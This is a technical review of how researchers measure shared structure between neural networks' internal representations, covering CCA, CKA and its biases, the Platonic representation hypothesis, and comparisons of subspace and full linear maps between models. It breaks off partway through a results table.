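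The weights come from only one network, so swapping the networks can change the score. The method is also close to ordinary regression. Kornblith and colleagues prove that squaring both the correlations and the dot products in the weights turns the score into the R² of a least-squares map. The R² of the map from A to B is therefore the average of the squared canonical correlations, with each pair weighted by its share of B's variance. This means R² can be very low even when one pair is perfectly correlated.

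### The shared response model

CCA compares two networks at a time. The shared response model, which Lu and colleagues borrowed from brain imaging, can align many at once. It looks for a common set of k coordinates S, with one row per input, and for each network a matrix Wᵢ that places those coordinates in the network's own activation space:

minimise Σᵢ ‖Xᵢ − SWᵢᵀ‖², subject to WᵢᵀWᵢ = I.

The constraint makes the columns of each Wᵢ perpendicular unit vectors, so the maps can rotate the shared coordinates but not stretch them. If the maps are fixed, the best S is the average of the projected states XᵢWᵢ, and if S is fixed, each Wᵢ solves a Procrustes problem. Alternating between updating S and updating the maps lowers the error at each step, but may not reach the best overall solution. As a check, Lu and colleagues applied ten random rotations to one network's states and found that the model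 could realign them.

Two networks provably fit the model perfectly if and only if they agree on the similarity between every pair of inputs. For ten small image classifiers, the model explained 91% of the held-out variance in the last hidden layer after training on CIFAR-10, and 89% after training on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. The fit was worse in earlier layers and in a larger architecture, ResNet18.

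The baseline for these figures is above zero because S is an average that includes each network's own state. For N unrelated networks with equal variance and as many shared coordinates as units, S explains 1/N of the variance. This baseline is 10% for ten networks, far below 91%, but 50% for two.

### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks, doesn't look for matching directions. It measures the similarity between every pair of inputs within each network and then checks whether the two networks agree. In the linear version, the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their activation vectors, and the score is

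CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either space or rescaling it as a whole does not change the score, but stretching some directions more than others does.

Kornblith and colleagues also write linear CKA in terms of principal components, which shows how closely it is related to CCA. Both measures use the squared cosine, computed over the inputs, between each component of A and each component of B. The mean squared canonical correlation adds these up with equal weight, while linear CKA weights each one by the variances of both components and then normalises the total. Linear CKA gives a score but no map, so it can suggest that a shared subspace exists without providing the directions needed to use it.

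The cosine between two components here is the correlation between their values across the inputs. Weighting these cosines by variance made a large difference in a test that Kornblith and colleagues ran on ten image classifiers with the same architecture but different random initial weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another was the one at the same depth. They repeated the test on ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

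| Measure | Image classifiers | Transformer encoders, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |

The CCA measures were of little use on the classifiers, where guessing would be right about 11% of the time. On the transformers' residual stream, however, all of them did better than linear CKA, so CKA's advantage depends on the architecture.

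The same weighting lets a few large components dominate the score. Suppose two networks share one direction with variance 100, and each also has 99 unrelated directions with variance 1. Linear CKA is 100²/(100² + 99), or 0.99, although the networks share only one of their 100 dimensions. The mean canonical correlation is 0.01, and the R² of the best linear map is 0.50.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analyse what happens when one group of states moves away from the rest. They compare a set of states with a copy in which the group has moved a distance c in some direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

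f/(1 − f) × ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² × √D,

where f is the fraction of states in the smaller group, m is that group's original mean, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of the original states and D is an effective number of dimensions. If the smaller group is a single outlier among tens of thousands of states, f is tiny and the limit is usually close to zero, even though every other state is unchanged.

An experiment on an image classifier confirmed the effect. Moving some of the states in a direction that kept the classes separable reduced CKA to nearly 0, but a single linear classifier still sorted both the original and altered states with more than 90% accuracy. In another test, the network was retrained so that a chart of CKA between its layers resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot. Its accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%, compared with 85.9% originally.

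These manipulations are deliberate, and Davari and colleagues say that some may not arise in many applications. But they also describe natural cases. Earlier researchers had traced the high CKA between late layers of very large networks to a few dominant inputs. Earlier researchers had also found that CKA barely changes when low-variance components are removed, even when a probe's accuracy drops sharply. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together.

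### The measures on the worked example

In the two-unit example, the networks share a quantity s with variance 1, and each also has an unrelated quantity, a or b, with variance 9. Whitening divides a and b by 3, so every quantity has variance 1. The canonical correlations are then 1 for s and 0 for the pair a and b. CCA recovers s exactly, and the rank-one map built from the first canonical pair is the best full map.

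The single-number scores vary much more. The table also covers the reverse case, where the networks share the quantity with variance 9 and the unrelated quantities have variance 1.

| Measure | Shared variance 1 | Shared variance 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, keeping one component | 0 | 1 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| R² of the best full map | 0.10 | 0.90 |
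| Linear CKA | 1/82 ≈ 0.01 | 81/82 ≈ 0.99 |

In the first case, keeping only the top principal component discards s and leaves a and b, which are unrelated. With the usual 99% threshold, SVCCA would keep both components and give 0.5, the same as CCA. Linear CKA depends most on high-variance components because it squares the variances, so s has a weight of 1, compared with 81 for a or b.

The coordinate that the shared response model finds depends on the number of networks, N. With one shared coordinate, using s reduces the total squared error per input by N, while using the unrelated quantities reduces it by 9. The model therefore averages a and b into a meaningless coordinate when there are two networks, but finds s when there are ten of the same kind.

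None of these scores, including R², depends on which quantity B's output uses, so a CKA of 0.01 or 0.99 can mislead about behaviour. Klabunde and colleagues observe in *ReSi* that similarity has no general ground truth, so one can only judge a measure against a chosen purpose.

### The sample-size trap

The example assumes we know the true correlations. In practice we estimate them from a finite number of inputs, and CCA can then find perfect correlations in pure noise.

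After centring, each unit's activations on the n inputs sum to zero, so they lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. If the two layers span subspaces of d_A and d_B dimensions within it, those subspaces share at least d_A + d_B − (n − 1) dimensions whenever that number is positive. Each shared dimension gives a canonical correlation of exactly 1, whatever the data. Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016), in *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support*, state the same result for uncentred data, with n in place of n − 1.

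Two layers with 2,048 units each, compared on 3,000 inputs, therefore have at least 2,048 + 2,048 − 2,999 = 1,097 perfect correlations, even if both contain random numbers. The other correlations are inflated too. For unrelated layers of equal width d and n inputs, the expected mean squared canonical correlation is d/(n − 1), which is 0.68 here. When the layers have at least as many units as there are inputs, Kornblith and colleagues prove that every measure with CCA's invariance gives the same score to all full-rank representations.

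Having more inputs than this removes the perfect correlations but not the bias. With 20,480 inputs, ten per unit, unrelated layers have a mean squared correlation of about 0.10. Their largest correlation is about 0.6, and still about 0.2 with 204,800 inputs, according to the standard large-sample theory for independent Gaussian data. In a simulation with 20 dimensions per dataset and 200 samples, Song and colleagues could not tell from the correlations alone that only three were real.

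The directions are also unreliable, which matters more if the aim is to build a map. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023), in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, study data in which a few real correlations are hidden in noise. They prove that if the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of samples, the estimated canonical variables lie on a cone around the true ones rather than converging to them. The angle between them shrinks only as the number of samples per dimension increases. A formula can correct the estimated sizes of strong enough correlations, but it does not remove the error in the directions.

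Linear CKA has a milder form of the problem. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the standard estimate approaches 1 even for unrelated random data as the ratio of units to inputs grows. Two unrelated layers, each with 2,048 units and activations that vary equally in all directions, have an estimated CKA of about 0.41 on 3,000 inputs. A debiased version corrects this and can take negative values.

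### Remedies

One remedy is to reduce each layer to its main principal components before applying CCA. Keeping r_A and r_B components with r_A + r_B ≤ n − 1 avoids the forced perfect correlations, but the total must be far below n − 1 to make the bias small. Song and colleagues show that adding components never lowers the estimated correlations, so scores are comparable only if they use the same number of components.

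Keeping too few components can discard shared directions, because these may not have the highest variance. In one simulation, each dataset contained three correlated signals with variance 1.5 and two stronger unrelated signals with variance 5. The estimates were best with five components. Keeping fewer lost some of the shared signals, and keeping more added noise.

Regularisation avoids a sharp cutoff by reducing how much whitening scales up low-variance directions. The canonical ridge method does this by replacing XᵀX with XᵀX + κI, and likewise for Y. Kornblith and colleagues show that, with suitable normalisation, the method gives the mean squared canonical correlation when there is no penalty, the R² of linear regression when the penalty on one network is very large, and linear CKA when both penalties are very large. They consider it less useful for measuring similarity because the score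 depends on κ. This is less of a problem when building a map, since one can choose the κ that gives the best predictions on new inputs.

Sparse CCA, another form of regularisation, restricts each canonical direction to a few units. *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity* (2025) develops a version for biological data with many variables. Song and colleagues warn that sparse CCA works poorly when the true directions are not sparse. This is a serious concern for a residual stream, where there is little reason to expect a shared direction to involve only a few units.

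As with R², one should measure the correlations on held-out inputs, where they scatter around zero if the networks are unrelated. If the networks are related, the first held-out correlation tends to be too low because the estimated directions are slightly wrong, while the first training correlation is too high.

Another check is to shuffle the rows of Y, so that each state of A is paired with B's state for a different input, and repeat the analysis. Shuffling destroys any real relationship but keeps the widths, the variance spectra and the number of inputs, so it shows what score to expect by chance. In the example with 3,000 inputs, the shuffled data would also give at least 1,097 perfect correlations. For language models, it is safer to hold out and shuffle whole documents, because neighbouring tokens have related states, so 100,000 tokens from a few texts provide much less evidence than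 100,000 independent tokens would.

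## How much do independently trained networks share?

Estimates of how much independently trained networks have in common range from almost nothing to nearly everything, mainly because researchers measure different things. The same two networks may have few matching units, a moderate number of matching directions, and broadly similar distances between their representations of inputs.

### Units and groups of units

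Li and colleagues compared four image classifiers and found that many units in one network had no close counterpart in another. In the first layer, 17% of one network's units did not correlate above 0.5 with any unit in another. This share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

Li and colleagues then looked for matching groups of units by predicting each unit of one network from a weighted sum of the other's units, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units predicted each target almost as well as all 256 did. In the first, using an average of 4.7 units instead of all 96 raised the error moderately. Clustering the first layer's weights revealed small groups, such as four units in each network that span similar four-dimensional subspaces. Li and colleagues concluded that the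 networks learn common low-dimensional subspaces but different basis vectors for them.

This evidence comes only from the first two layers. In the next three, even maps trained without a penalty predicted poorly, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks differed or the maps were badly trained. A mild penalty lowered the error in every layer, which suggests that the unpenalised maps were not the best available. Lenc and Vedaldi's stitching results also suggest that the first four layers of such classifiers share at least the information the task needs.

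Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, defined precisely when two groups of units match. A set X of units in one network and a set Y in another form an ε-approximate match if, for every unit in X, the vector z of its activations over all the inputs lies within ε‖z‖ of the subspace spanned by Y, and the same holds for every unit in Y relative to the subspace spanned by X. If ε = 0, the match is exact and the two sets span the same subspace.

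The union of two matches is also a match, so every pair of layers has one maximum match that contains all the others. An algorithm can find it by starting with all the units in both layers and repeatedly discarding any that lie too far from the span of the other network's remaining units, until none are left to discard. Wang and colleagues also define a simple match as one that is not a union of smaller matches, and prove that every match is a union of simple ones. Many simple matches between single units would mean that individual units correspond across the networks, while large simple matches would mean that units correspond only as groups.

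Wang and colleagues trained five copies each of several image classifiers and measured the share of units in the maximum match. This share was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. It was sometimes higher in layers near the input and output, which they attribute to the networks having the same images and correct answers. Even in those layers, they found few small simple matches.

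They leave open whether the networks really differ this much or the measure is at fault. The two-unit example from earlier shows how the measure can fail. Network A's units are s and a, and network B's are (s − b)/√2 and (s + b)/√2. The relative distance from each of B's units to the span of A's is about 0.95, so for any smaller ε the procedure discards both, leaving nothing to match A's units. The maximum match is then empty, even though the networks share s exactly and CCA finds it. A low score can therefore mean that the networks share little or that their units mix shared and private directions.

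### Single directions

Measuring directions instead of units avoids this problem. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Common Principal Subspace of Deep Features in Neural Networks*, reported very close agreement between networks trained on the same images, including classifiers trained with labels and autoencoders trained without them. They stacked each network's activation vectors as rows of a matrix and computed its first left singular vector, a vector with one entry per input. For most pairs of networks, the angle between these vectors was around 10 degrees. Early in training, the vectors were typically 70 to 80 degrees from those of the trained networks.

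The "subspace" here is a single direction, the first singular vector. It accounted for more than half of the sum of squares in the networks that Liu and colleagues examined, but the second to sixth singular vectors showed no consistent agreement. The first vector may also reflect little of what the networks learned. Liu and colleagues describe decomposing the matrix of activation vectors without subtracting column means. If activations are never negative, as is usual after the common ReLU function, the first singular vector largely reflects their average level. Two unrelated vectors whose entries vary by only 12% around a positive mean have a cosine of about 0.985, which corresponds to an angle of about 10 degrees. Liu and colleagues checked that the entries were not identical, but similar entries would be enough to produce close agreement. Shuffling one network's inputs would show how much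 of the agreement depends on how inputs are paired across networks.

In a much larger study, *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) scored directions individually. They used ridge regression to predict each principal component of a network's layers from the activations of every other network in a set, one network at a time. The component's universality is the median correlation between predicted and actual values on held-out images, so a score near 1 means most of the other networks contain the same information in linear form.

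They examined more than 200,000 components from three sets of trained image networks. The 20 networks in the first set differed only in their random initialization, the 19 in the second had different architectures but the same task, and the nine in the third had the same architecture but different tasks. In all three sets, most components scored near 0 for universality and a small subset scored near 1. The shared components appeared at every depth, not just in early layers that detect edges and colours. In the last hidden layer of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal components grouped images by content, such as food, animals and sports, while the 100 least universal did not.

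The number of shared directions may be an underestimate. Chen and Bonner had 872 images for these regressions, far fewer than the number of units in a typical network, and a regression with so little data will often miss a weak relationship. Counting components also gives the smallest the same weight as the largest. Universal components tended to have high variance, so the shared part is a larger fraction of the variance than of the directions, although some of the top ten components had low scores.

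Chen and Bonner also found universal components in 20 untrained networks, so sharing does not always depend on learning. These components arose because random filters respond to the same regularities in natural images, and they mostly reflected simple properties such as brightness gradients.

They also found that reducing a network to its 5 or 10 most universal dimensions barely changed its measured similarity to human brain activity. This does not show that two networks share only ten dimensions, because the comparison was with brains and the similarity score depended mostly on high-variance directions. In *High-dimensional alignment of neural networks and visual cortex*, Shen, Conwell and Bonner (2024) compared an image classifier with the visual cortex one pair of directions at a time and found thousands of shared dimensions. Many of these had so little variance that they would barely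 affect the usual similarity scores.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) extended the search to 162 vision models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. For each model, they computed the similarity between every pair of 22,248 object images and broke the resulting matrix down into 50 non-negative dimensions. For every two models, they paired the dimensions one to one and measured how well each pair agreed, correcting for chance. A dimension's score is its average agreement with its partners in all the other models.

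Scores for the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. For comparison, repeated analyses of a single model had a median agreement of 0.84. People who looked at the images with the highest values on each dimension found no common theme for 78% of the least shared dimensions and 4% of the most shared. Most of the widely shared dimensions corresponded to kinds of objects.

A dimension's score had almost no relation to how much it contributed to its own model's similarity structure. This seems to conflict with Chen and Bonner's finding that shared components tend to have high variance, but Mahner and colleagues kept only 50 dimensions per model and so had already dropped most of the weak ones. Among the strong dimensions that remain, those specific to one model contribute as much to its similarity structure as the shared ones. A map limited to the shared dimensions would therefore lose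 a substantial part of each model's structure.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

These studies measure how much networks share at one time. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' representations grow more alike as the networks become larger and more capable, even between image models and text models, because all of them approach the same statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

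The main evidence comes from images paired with captions. A vision model processes each image, a language model processes its caption, and a measure called mutual nearest neighbours compares their internal states. For each pair, the measure takes the ten most similar images according to the vision model and the ten most similar captions according to the language model, then counts how many pairs appear on both lists. More capable language models agreed better with vision models. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues saw this trend only with nearest neighbours, and that linear CKA and similar measures are less consistent.

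In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways larger models can score higher without being more alike. One is width. Unrelated layers get a positive CKA score when they have many units relative to the number of inputs, as discussed earlier. The experiments used 1,024 image–caption pairs and representations with up to eight times that many dimensions. With 1,024 inputs and activations that vary equally in all directions, widening one of two unrelated 1,024-unit layers to 8,192 units raises their expected CKA from about 0.50 to about 0.67. The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours doesn't depend on width. It is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n the number of inputs, which is about 0.01 here.

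Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A deeper model has more layer pairs to compare, so the highest score rises even if all the similarities are due to chance.

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that extends the shuffling check described earlier to the search over layers. They apply each shuffle identically to every layer, search all the layer pairs again, and record the highest score. They then rescale the scores so that the value only 5% of the shuffles exceed becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1.

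They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on Procrustes alignment, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, and for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. The correction therefore removed most, but not all, of the trend in global similarity. This result concerns only the trend, and two models can have considerable global similarity that does not grow with capability.

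After the correction, even a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs showed no agreement between the models. Their representations are therefore increasingly similar in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

The trend may also not hold within a single kind of model. Among the vision models that Mahner and colleagues studied, the average universality of a model's dimensions was almost uncorrelated with its accuracy (−0.04 across 101 models) and its number of parameters (0.08 across 162). Their score requires entire dimensions to match, so it could miss a gradual rise in shared neighbours.

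### Near and distant sentences

Agreement between language models also depends on the inputs used to compare them. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to recent models with up to 7 billion parameters. They averaged each model's second-to-last-layer states over the tokens of a sentence. Their basic measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), lists the distances between all pairs of sentences in each model and computes the rank correlation between two models' lists. Random pairings would give a score of about zero.

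The new version computes the same correlation over nearby sentences only. It includes a pair of sentences if either one is among the other's k nearest neighbours in at least one of the models. With 10,000 sentences from the web, the correlation was about 0.10 at k = 50, 0.31 at k = 2,000, and about 0.53 with all pairs. The two models' representations therefore match fairly well in the broad layout of the sentences, such as which topics are far apart, but poorly in the order of distances within a neighbourhood.

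Part of this gap comes from the measure. Distances within a neighbourhood span a narrow range, so a given amount of noise lowers their correlation more. The selection rule also includes pairs that are close in one model and distant in the other, but leaves out pairs that are distant in both, which would raise the correlation. Wu and Khosla show with simulated data that agreement can be higher locally than globally, so their definition does not always make local agreement lower. Still, the figure of 0.10 does not mean that models share only a tenth of their local structure.

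This can be consistent with Gröger and colleagues' finding that local agreement held up better than global agreement. They asked whether agreement rises with capability, while Wu and Khosla compared local and global agreement within the same pairs of models. If local agreement rose from 0.05 to 0.15 as models improved while global agreement stayed at 0.5, both findings would hold. The two studies also measured different local properties. Mutual nearest neighbours depends only on which inputs are neighbours, while local RSA depends on the distances, and Gröger and colleagues also found little agreement about local distances.

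Wu and Khosla then changed the sentences to find out what the models' representations have in common. In one series of tests, they gave one model the original sentences and the other an altered version.

| Change to one model's sentences | RSA, original sentences | RSA, one set altered |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Words in random order | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Content words only, in random order | 0.47 | 0.21 |
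| Logical scope, such as "a person" for "nobody" | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Rewording sentences without changing their meaning preserved agreement between networks, while changing their meaning through negation reduced it sharply. Other changes of meaning had almost no effect, including swapping who did what to whom (as in "the doctor advised the president" for "the president advised the doctor"), changing which noun belonged to which clause, and reversing the order of two sentences. Much of the agreement on such sentences therefore seems to come from the words they contain. Averaging over tokens may contribute, because it can hide differences in word order.

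Vocabulary could also explain part of the drop for logical scope, because these changes usually add or remove a word like "nobody". Wu and Khosla argue that vocabulary isn't the full explanation, since the drop is smallest in the first layer and grows towards the middle of the network.

Other tests gave both models the same unusual text. Agreement was 0.38 for lists of real words, 0.34 for sentences with invented content words, and 0.31 for lists of invented words. Some of what language models share must therefore come from simpler properties of text than meaning, such as spelling or length.

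Sentences with similar meanings are not necessarily close together in a model's activation space. Agreement between models averaged 0.50 among 50 paraphrases of one sentence, about the same as among unrelated sentences (0.48). It was lowest, at 0.33, among sentences with the same grammatical form but different content. So the weak agreement within geometric neighbourhoods does not mean that models agree only about broad differences of topic.

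### Signal, bias and noise

Bangachev and colleagues, at MIT, offer a statistical explanation of why models agree on some relationships and not others. They assume that every input has a small number of attributes. A photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, has attributes related to bridges and tourist attractions. A model's state for the input is

r = A(z ∘ m) + η,

where z is a list of zeros and ones that marks the attributes present, m gives each one a strength, ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the columns of A are the directions the model uses for the attributes. The term η is noise. Only z is the same for every model, so it is the signal. The strengths and directions depend on architecture and training, and Bangachev and colleagues call their effect bias.

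If all states have length 1, the similarity of two inputs is their dot product. This is the sum of a term that grows with the number of attributes they share and errors from overlapping directions and noise. Suppose each input has 30 attributes of equal strength and the errors never exceed 0.2. Two inputs that share 24 attributes then have a similarity of at least 0.6 in every model, and two that share 3 have at most 0.3, so the first pair is closer together in all models. But the order could differ between models when one pair shares 24 attributes and another shares 25, or when one shares 3 and another shares 4.

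Bangachev and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why neighbourhoods can agree while the global geometry differs. It also fits Wu and Khosla's results, because coarse distinctions survive the errors but fine ones, which include nearly all the distinctions within a neighbourhood, do not.

They tested each part of the account on 30 sets of representations from language, text-embedding, vision and combined image–text models with up to 4 billion parameters:

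- For the signal, they trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features and compared the features active for each input. Agreement on nearest neighbours was usually higher than for the original states, especially between images and text.
- For the bias, they subtracted each model's average state and rescaled the result to length 1. This raised agreement for all pairs of models.
- For the noise, they compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words. Agreement fell roughly in proportion to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency. Statistical estimates usually have errors of this form, so the pattern suggests that models represent rare words less precisely because they have seen fewer examples.

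The word frequency result held when the words were limited to those that are single tokens for every model, and when they were limited to one part of speech. The evidence for the signal is less direct, because sparse autoencoders also remove small variations from a state. The agreement could rise because they filter out noise, even if the features they find are not the true attributes.

The account also gives another reason why wider models score higher. Attribute directions can overlap less in a wider space, which reduces the errors and makes the models genuinely more alike. Bangachev and colleagues found that the directions learned by their autoencoders overlapped less in wider models. This effect could occur alongside the statistical artefact that Gröger and colleagues describe, but a real increase in similarity should remain after their correction, which removed most of the trend in CKA.

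If the account is right, the structure that networks share is sparse but not low-dimensional, as with superposition. A small subspace could then carry a few chosen attributes between models, but it could not contain everything they have in common.

### Shared states and shared weights

All these measurements compare activation vectors. A claim that networks share a subspace of weights is about their parameters, for example whether a few patterns of weights can reproduce the matrices of many models. Neither kind of similarity implies the other. As the rotation argument shows, a single rotation can perfectly align the states of two transformers whose weight matrices look unrelated. Weights drawn from the same small subspace can also produce different states, because small differences can grow from layer to layer.

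Weights can also help explain why networks have similar states, even when the weights don't share a subspace. Bangachev and colleagues mention one such proposal, which assumes that the weights of trained networks are independent samples from the same distribution. Networks could then have similar statistics even if no particular direction in one network's weights recurs in another's.

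## Do subspace maps perform better or worse than full maps?

A subspace map can never fit the training data better than the best full map, because every subspace map is also a possible full map. It may still do better on new inputs, because it is less able to fit noise in the training data. Some direct comparisons have favoured subspace maps and others full maps. The outcome depends on how many paired inputs the researchers had and whether they measured squared error, retrieval, readout or behaviour.

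### Why restriction can help

A full map between two 4,096-dimensional layers has 16.8 million coefficients, but experiments often fit it using only a few hundred paired inputs. With 300 inputs, infinitely many maps fit the training data perfectly, and most of them predict activations badly on new inputs.

Once the subspaces are fixed, a map between two 64-dimensional subspaces has 64² = 4,096 coefficients. Choosing the subspaces adds about 258,000 degrees of freedom per network, for a total of about 520,000. But if each subspace is spanned by its network's top principal components, we can estimate it from that network's states alone, using unpaired inputs, which are usually plentiful. Paired inputs are then needed only to estimate the 4,096 coefficients.

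Orthogonality restricts a map in a different way. A rotation of the whole 4,096-dimensional space has about 8.4 million degrees of freedom, half as many as a full map. It is less flexible than this count implies, because it can't stretch a weak, noisy direction into a strong one.

Standard regression theory shows when a smaller map pays off. Suppose A's principal components are independent and Gaussian, and least squares predicts one unit of B from p of them using n inputs. If the best possible prediction has error variance σ², the expected error on new inputs is

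σ² × (1 + p/(n − p − 1)).

With 1,000 inputs, using 512 components roughly doubles the error, while using 64 raises it by 7%. The 64-component map therefore has lower error unless dropping the other 448 components raises σ² by more than about 92%. With 10,000 inputs, it has higher error once dropping those components raises σ² by more than about 5%.

Reduced-rank regression looks for the best map of rank k directly, instead of first choosing components by their variance in A. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, writes the map as M = UVᵀ, where U and V have k columns each, and minimises the squared error ‖Y − XUVᵀ‖².

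Csiszárik and colleagues give the solution, which is to fit the full map M, find the k main directions of its predictions XM, and project the predictions onto them. This keeps the directions of B in which A predicts the most variance. The first step needs enough data, because with fewer inputs than units, the full map usually reproduces Y exactly, and the method then selects B's own principal components even if they are unrelated to A.

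### Five language models in one shared space

Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, compared the two kinds of map on five language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Four are transformers, and the fifth, Mamba, is a state-space model, which compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size state. Gabriel and colleagues wrote two sets of 200 short texts and averaged each model's states over the tokens in each text. Their main comparison used the 160 texts in each set that were neither code nor in a foreign language. They fitted the maps on 128 texts and tested retrieval among the other 32, where guessing would be right 3% of the time, and rotated the split so that every text was tested.

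Their full maps were separate least-squares regressions for each of the 20 ordered pairs of models. For the restricted maps they used generalized Procrustes analysis, which aligns all the models at once:

1. Centre each model's states and reduce them to their 100 main principal components.
2. Take one model's reduced states as a provisional consensus.
3. Rotate every model's states to match the consensus as closely as possible, using the ordinary Procrustes formula.
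4. Replace the consensus with the average of the rotated states, and repeat from step 3 until the error stops falling.

The result resembles the shared response model, except that each model's subspace comes from its own variance rather than from what the models share. To match A's states with B's, one rotates both into the common space and compares them there.

At the final layer, these rotations retrieved the matching text 91 to 93% of the time, compared with 82 to 85% for the full maps. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the models, the full maps did better, at 56 to 67% compared with 26 to 40% for the rotations.

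The two methods hardly differ in rank, so it is hard to credit the final-layer result to the smaller subspace. When there are fewer inputs than units, the usual least-squares solution is the one with the smallest coefficients, and its rank cannot exceed the number of inputs. The "full" maps therefore had a rank of at most 128, compared with 100 for the rotations. The methods also differ in that only the rotations preserve lengths and only the rotations draw on all five models together. An unrestricted regression within the same 100 components would have separated the effect of orthogonality from that of rank, but Gabriel and colleagues did not run one.

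They attribute the reversal in the middle layers to differences between the models that a rotation is too rigid to capture, but their measurements suggest a more specific cause. In the middle layers of the four transformers, two principal components hold 98 to 99.8% of the variance, so cosine similarity depends almost entirely on those two. A rotation can predict B's dominant components only from components of A that are also large, whereas least squares can amplify A's weak components if they are informative. If this is the reason, rescaling the components to equal variance before rotating should close much of the gap.

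Retrieval improved as Gabriel and colleagues increased the number of components, then levelled off at about 200. They first attributed this to the models, but later noticed that it reflected the sample size. After centring, 128 states span at most 127 dimensions, so any further components add no information. The plateau therefore isn't evidence of how many directions the models share.

The shared space also worked poorly on some kinds of text. Gabriel and colleagues fitted it on the eight prose categories and tested retrieval among ten new items of one type, where guessing would score 10%. Accuracy was 90% for commands and for lists but 30% for mathematical expressions. Numerals were not the main problem, since ordinary prose full of numbers scored 81% while dense symbolic notation scored 24%.

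A failure like this could mean that the models represent notation differently, or that the fitting texts did not reveal the directions the models use for it. The second explanation accounts for much of the failure on code and foreign-language text. When Gabriel and colleagues added such texts to the fitting data, retrieval of held-out examples rose from 45% to 84%, while accuracy on the original categories fell by only 2 points. They did not try this with notation. A least-squares map with the smallest coefficients also ignores any direction of A that the fitting texts do not span.

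The space supported good retrieval but was not useful for predicting which model would answer a question correctly. For Pythia, one of the five models, questions that were close together in the space tended to get the same result, right or wrong, but only because the space separated arithmetic questions from factual ones. Pythia failed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of 24 factual questions correctly. Among the factual questions alone, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

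### Rotations with more data

If restricting a map helps mainly by preventing overfitting, the advantage should shrink as the data grow. In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) fitted rotations, least-squares maps and ridge maps on the same pairs of models, including face-recognition networks that describe each photograph with 512 numbers. All three maps could use the whole space, so the comparison separates the effect of orthogonality from that of rank.

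On the two larger datasets, with roughly 9,000 and 37,000 training images, the maps between face-recognition networks performed nearly equally well. This is weak evidence about which is better, because every map identified the right person at least 98.7% of the time, leaving almost no room for a difference. On the smallest dataset, with 3,500 training images, rotation was more accurate than least squares for one pair of networks (98.5% against 97.6%) and clearly less accurate for two others (78.0% against 83.7%, and 76.7% against 82.3%).

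For the last of those pairs, which map did better also depended on the test. Rubab and colleagues measured the share of same-person photo pairs the system accepts when it wrongly accepts 1% of pairs showing different people. By this measure, rotation did better, with 58.0% against 51.7%. The data and the maps were the same in both tests. Identification ranks the candidates for each photograph, while verification applies one similarity threshold to all pairs, and evidently a map can improve one while worsening the other.

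Language models provide a counterexample to Gabriel and colleagues' final-layer result. Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-way Representation Alignment*, matched translated sentences across ten languages, each with its own pretrained model. Rotations fitted to one pair of models at a time found the right translation 43.0% of the time. Fitting all the models jointly with generalized Procrustes raised this only to 43.3%, so joint fitting probably doesn't explain much of the advantage that Gabriel and colleagues found. Giving up orthogonality, with a version of CCA for many networks, improved retrieval to 48.7%.

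CCA's extra freedom was a disadvantage when the pairs were unreliable. After Achara and colleagues shuffled 75% of the training sentences in three languages, CCA lost more accuracy than the rotations did, as one would expect if rotations are less able to fit false pairings.

### Varying the rank alone

None of these comparisons changes only the rank. An independent researcher ran a comparison that does in 2026, using linear maps trained on 10,000 text samples, and posted the results on a forum. One experiment mapped states from Llama-3.2-1B to the larger Llama-3.2-3B and tested whether a linear probe could read the next token from the mapped states.

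| States given to the probe | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mapped, rank 4 | 19.1% |
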